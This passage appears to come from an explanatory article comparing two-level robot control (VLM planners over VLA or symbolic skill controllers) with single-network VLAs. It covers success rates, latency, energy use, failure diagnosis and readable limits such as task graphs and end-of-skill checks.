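In *HiRT*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a two-level design in which the levels are connected by a latent vector that people can't read. A 7-billion-parameter VLM processes the scene at intervals and passes this vector to a small, fast policy that has its own camera images. They compared the design on a real arm with a VLA that used the whole VLM to compute every movement, and with RT-1, a small policy that receives an encoded instruction but nothing from a VLM.

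| System | Cycles per second | Success, still objects | Success, moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-network VLA | 4.1 | 71.3% | 48% |
| HiRT | 9.8 | 70.0% | 75% |
| RT-1 | 20.1 | 55.0% | 18% |

The gain from 48% to 75% is evidence for separating a slow level from a fast one. It doesn't show that a latent vector works better than a readable message, because the team didn't test HiRT with words or image points in place of the vector. RT-1's low score suggests that speed alone isn't enough.

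The objects moved at only 1 cm/s. With still objects in the same scene, the single-network VLA took 9.25 seconds to finish and HiRT took 6.18 seconds. In those times, a moving object would travel about 9 cm with the VLA and 6 cm with HiRT.

Updating the vector less often also lowered HiRT's success rate. In a simulated kitchen, HiRT succeeded on 94.2% of familiar tasks when the VLM ran at every step, but on 63.4% when it ran every sixth step. Without training on deliberately outdated images, the success rate with the VLM running every sixth step was 52.2%.

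### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The fairest tests keep the robot and the training data the same. Shi and colleagues trained a single-level policy on the same data as Hi Robot but left out the separate reasoning step. Hi Robot, the two-level version, did better, especially when users corrected the robot partway through a task. *From Code to Action* (2025) used the same architecture for its single-level policy and the lower level of its two-level system. The two-level system could reuse instructions from simple tasks to complete longer ones.

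Google DeepMind ran a broader study, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. A VLM that sent written subgoals to a VLA performed better than the VLA alone, and carefully designing the connection between them improved performance much more. The gains were largest on long tasks and on instructions that required reasoning. However, the two-level system had an additional large model, whose knowledge may explain part of the advantage.

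Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with a version of π0.5, a VLA, on the same robot arms and in simulation. The two systems had very different training, with the VLA having learned from 350 hours of demonstrations on that type of arm.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Ignore distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Interpret a description, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
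| Complete several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

TiPToP's developers ran some of these trials themselves. In the 75 trials that an outside team ran on its own robot, the gap was smaller but still clear, with 42 successes for TiPToP and 27 for π0.5. π0.5 did better when a grasp slipped because it could try again. TiPToP couldn't, because it observes the scene only once, before it moves.

A VLA can outperform TiPToP when it has suitable training data. On MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household tasks, TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts and this version of π0.5 in 13.6%. The best VLA trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators reached 60.1%.

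A readable plan gave a much larger advantage in *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues. A simulated arm had to move a tower of blocks, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A symbolic planner with learned skills completed the three-block puzzle in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for a π0 network trained for the puzzle. With four blocks, which neither system had trained on, the planner-based system succeeded in 78% of attempts and the network in none.

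The plan may account for less of this gap than it seems. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves. The planner's system succeeded in 99% of single moves and the network in 87%. If each move has the same independent chance of success, this gives:

- 0.99⁷ ≈ 93% for the planner's system
- 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% for the network

Both estimates are close to the measured rates, so the difference could come mostly from how reliably each system moves a block. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the network's failures to inaccurate movements rather than a wrong order of steps. The estimates are rough, though, because many of the network's failures came early in the puzzle.

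On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks, layered and single-level systems now score almost the same. A planner with a VLA below it reached 98% in *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026), and a single VLA of the same type reached 97.6% in *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026). The two groups used different reinforcement learning methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A gap may reappear when conditions change. *NS-VLA* (2026) places a symbolic choice of skill above a neural controller and reports better results than single-level VLAs on all seven kinds of altered scene in a harder version of the benchmark.

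None of these studies tests Figure's argument. That would require training the same humanoid on the same data, once with merged control of arms and legs and once with separate controllers. A test of readability would also have to keep the levels the same and change only the message between them, from a latent vector to words or points. *Being-M0.7* comes closest, but its language version changed the form of the message and also removed a prediction about the scene.

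### Costs that success rates leave out

In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues count time, data, computation, energy and human effort as parts of a robot's efficiency. A robot with separate control levels needs less of some of these and more of others.

Critics of separation usually emphasise the engineering time it takes. TiPToP takes less than an hour to install on a supported robot, but that doesn't include the work of building it. Its developers had to adapt the planner to imperfect object shapes and write their own joint controller, because existing ones couldn't follow the planned motion accurately enough. With a VLA, much of this effort goes into collecting demonstrations instead.

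Planning also delays the first movement. In the six timed scenes, TiPToP spent 7 to 20 seconds observing and planning. It still finished sooner than π0.5 in five scenes and tied in the other, because π0.5 often hovered and repeated its grasps. These times cover only successful attempts.

VLM planners also add delays. In Duggan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took 63 seconds to write a plan for the block puzzle, and 16% of its plans were invalid. Two much smaller models answered within 2 seconds, but all their plans were invalid. Hu and colleagues found that small VLMs worked about as well as large ones on their tasks if they reasoned before answering. They recommend calling the VLM every 4 to 8 seconds, since longer intervals made the robot run out of time and shorter ones used more computation for little gain.

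In the block puzzle, the separated system needed far less computing power:

| | Planner with learned skills | π0 network |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ |
| Power while running | 19 W | 115 W |

Training π0 further for the puzzle used about 19 kilowatt-hours, which costs only a few euros, so the 40-hour wait after each change probably matters more to an engineer. The energy figure doesn't include π0's original training.

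Easier diagnosis can matter more than a slightly higher success rate. Suppose a merged robot fails 40 times in 1,000 cup deliveries and a separated one fails 50 times. Suppose also that an engineer can find the cause of a failure in 10 minutes from the separated robot's records of each level, but needs an hour of repeated tests on the merged robot, which has no such records. Diagnosing every failure then takes about 8 hours for the separated robot and 40 for the merged one. These diagnosis times are invented, and the comparisons of success rates don't include measured ones.

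### Learned skills inside readable limits

Designers can let a network control the motion and still use readable code to decide when the network may run, what it may command and when it has finished. Shen and colleagues propose using VLAs as skills inside TiPToP, so that a network could retry a slipped grasp while the planner keeps track of the task. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLA with a task graph, which lists the valid order of steps and the conditions for each branch. The paper applies this combination to clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments.

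| Limit | What a person can predict | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Task graph | Which skills can follow the current one | How the network will carry out a skill |
| Check at the end of a skill | The next skill won't start until the check passes | Why an attempt failed |
| Time limit | How long an attempt can last | Whether more time would have helped |
| Safety filter | Which commands can't reach the motors | Why the network proposed them |

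The benefit of a check depends on its accuracy. Suppose a learned grasp picks up a cup 80% of the time, and the robot may try up to three times. If attempts are independent and the check is wrong 5% of the time, the robot leaves with the cup in about 97% of deliveries and without it in about 1%. In the rest, it stops after the third rejected attempt. If the check is wrong 30% of the time, the robot leaves with the cup in about 85% of deliveries and without it in about 9%.

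Hu and colleagues similarly found that checking whether a subgoal was complete worked better than asking the VLM to predict how long the subgoal would take, and that moderate errors in the check did little harm but large ones reduced performance significantly. Their check had access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot doesn't have.

Retries don't help if the network makes the same mistake each time, as a policy that always reaches 6 cm too low would.

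The network must also follow its commands. Duggan and colleagues trained a second version of π0 to carry out single steps, but given correct plans, it never completed the three-block puzzle. With four blocks, the correct first move was to the middle area, but the arm seemed to follow the three-block pattern and carried the block to the right. The software sent the next command only after detecting that the current step was complete, so the fault was visible at that step, but the robot still failed. Hu and colleagues found that extra training on simulated demonstrations made their VLA worse, probably because it became less able to follow instructions worded slightly differently.

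Readable limits don't have to divide movements that depend on each other. A humanoid could use one network to carry bowls across a room and close a drawer with its hip on the way, with a check at the end that the bowls are on the counter. This keeps the coordination that Figure wants. But if a bowl falls, the record of skills and checks shows only that the skill failed, so the engineer has to search the whole movement for the cause.
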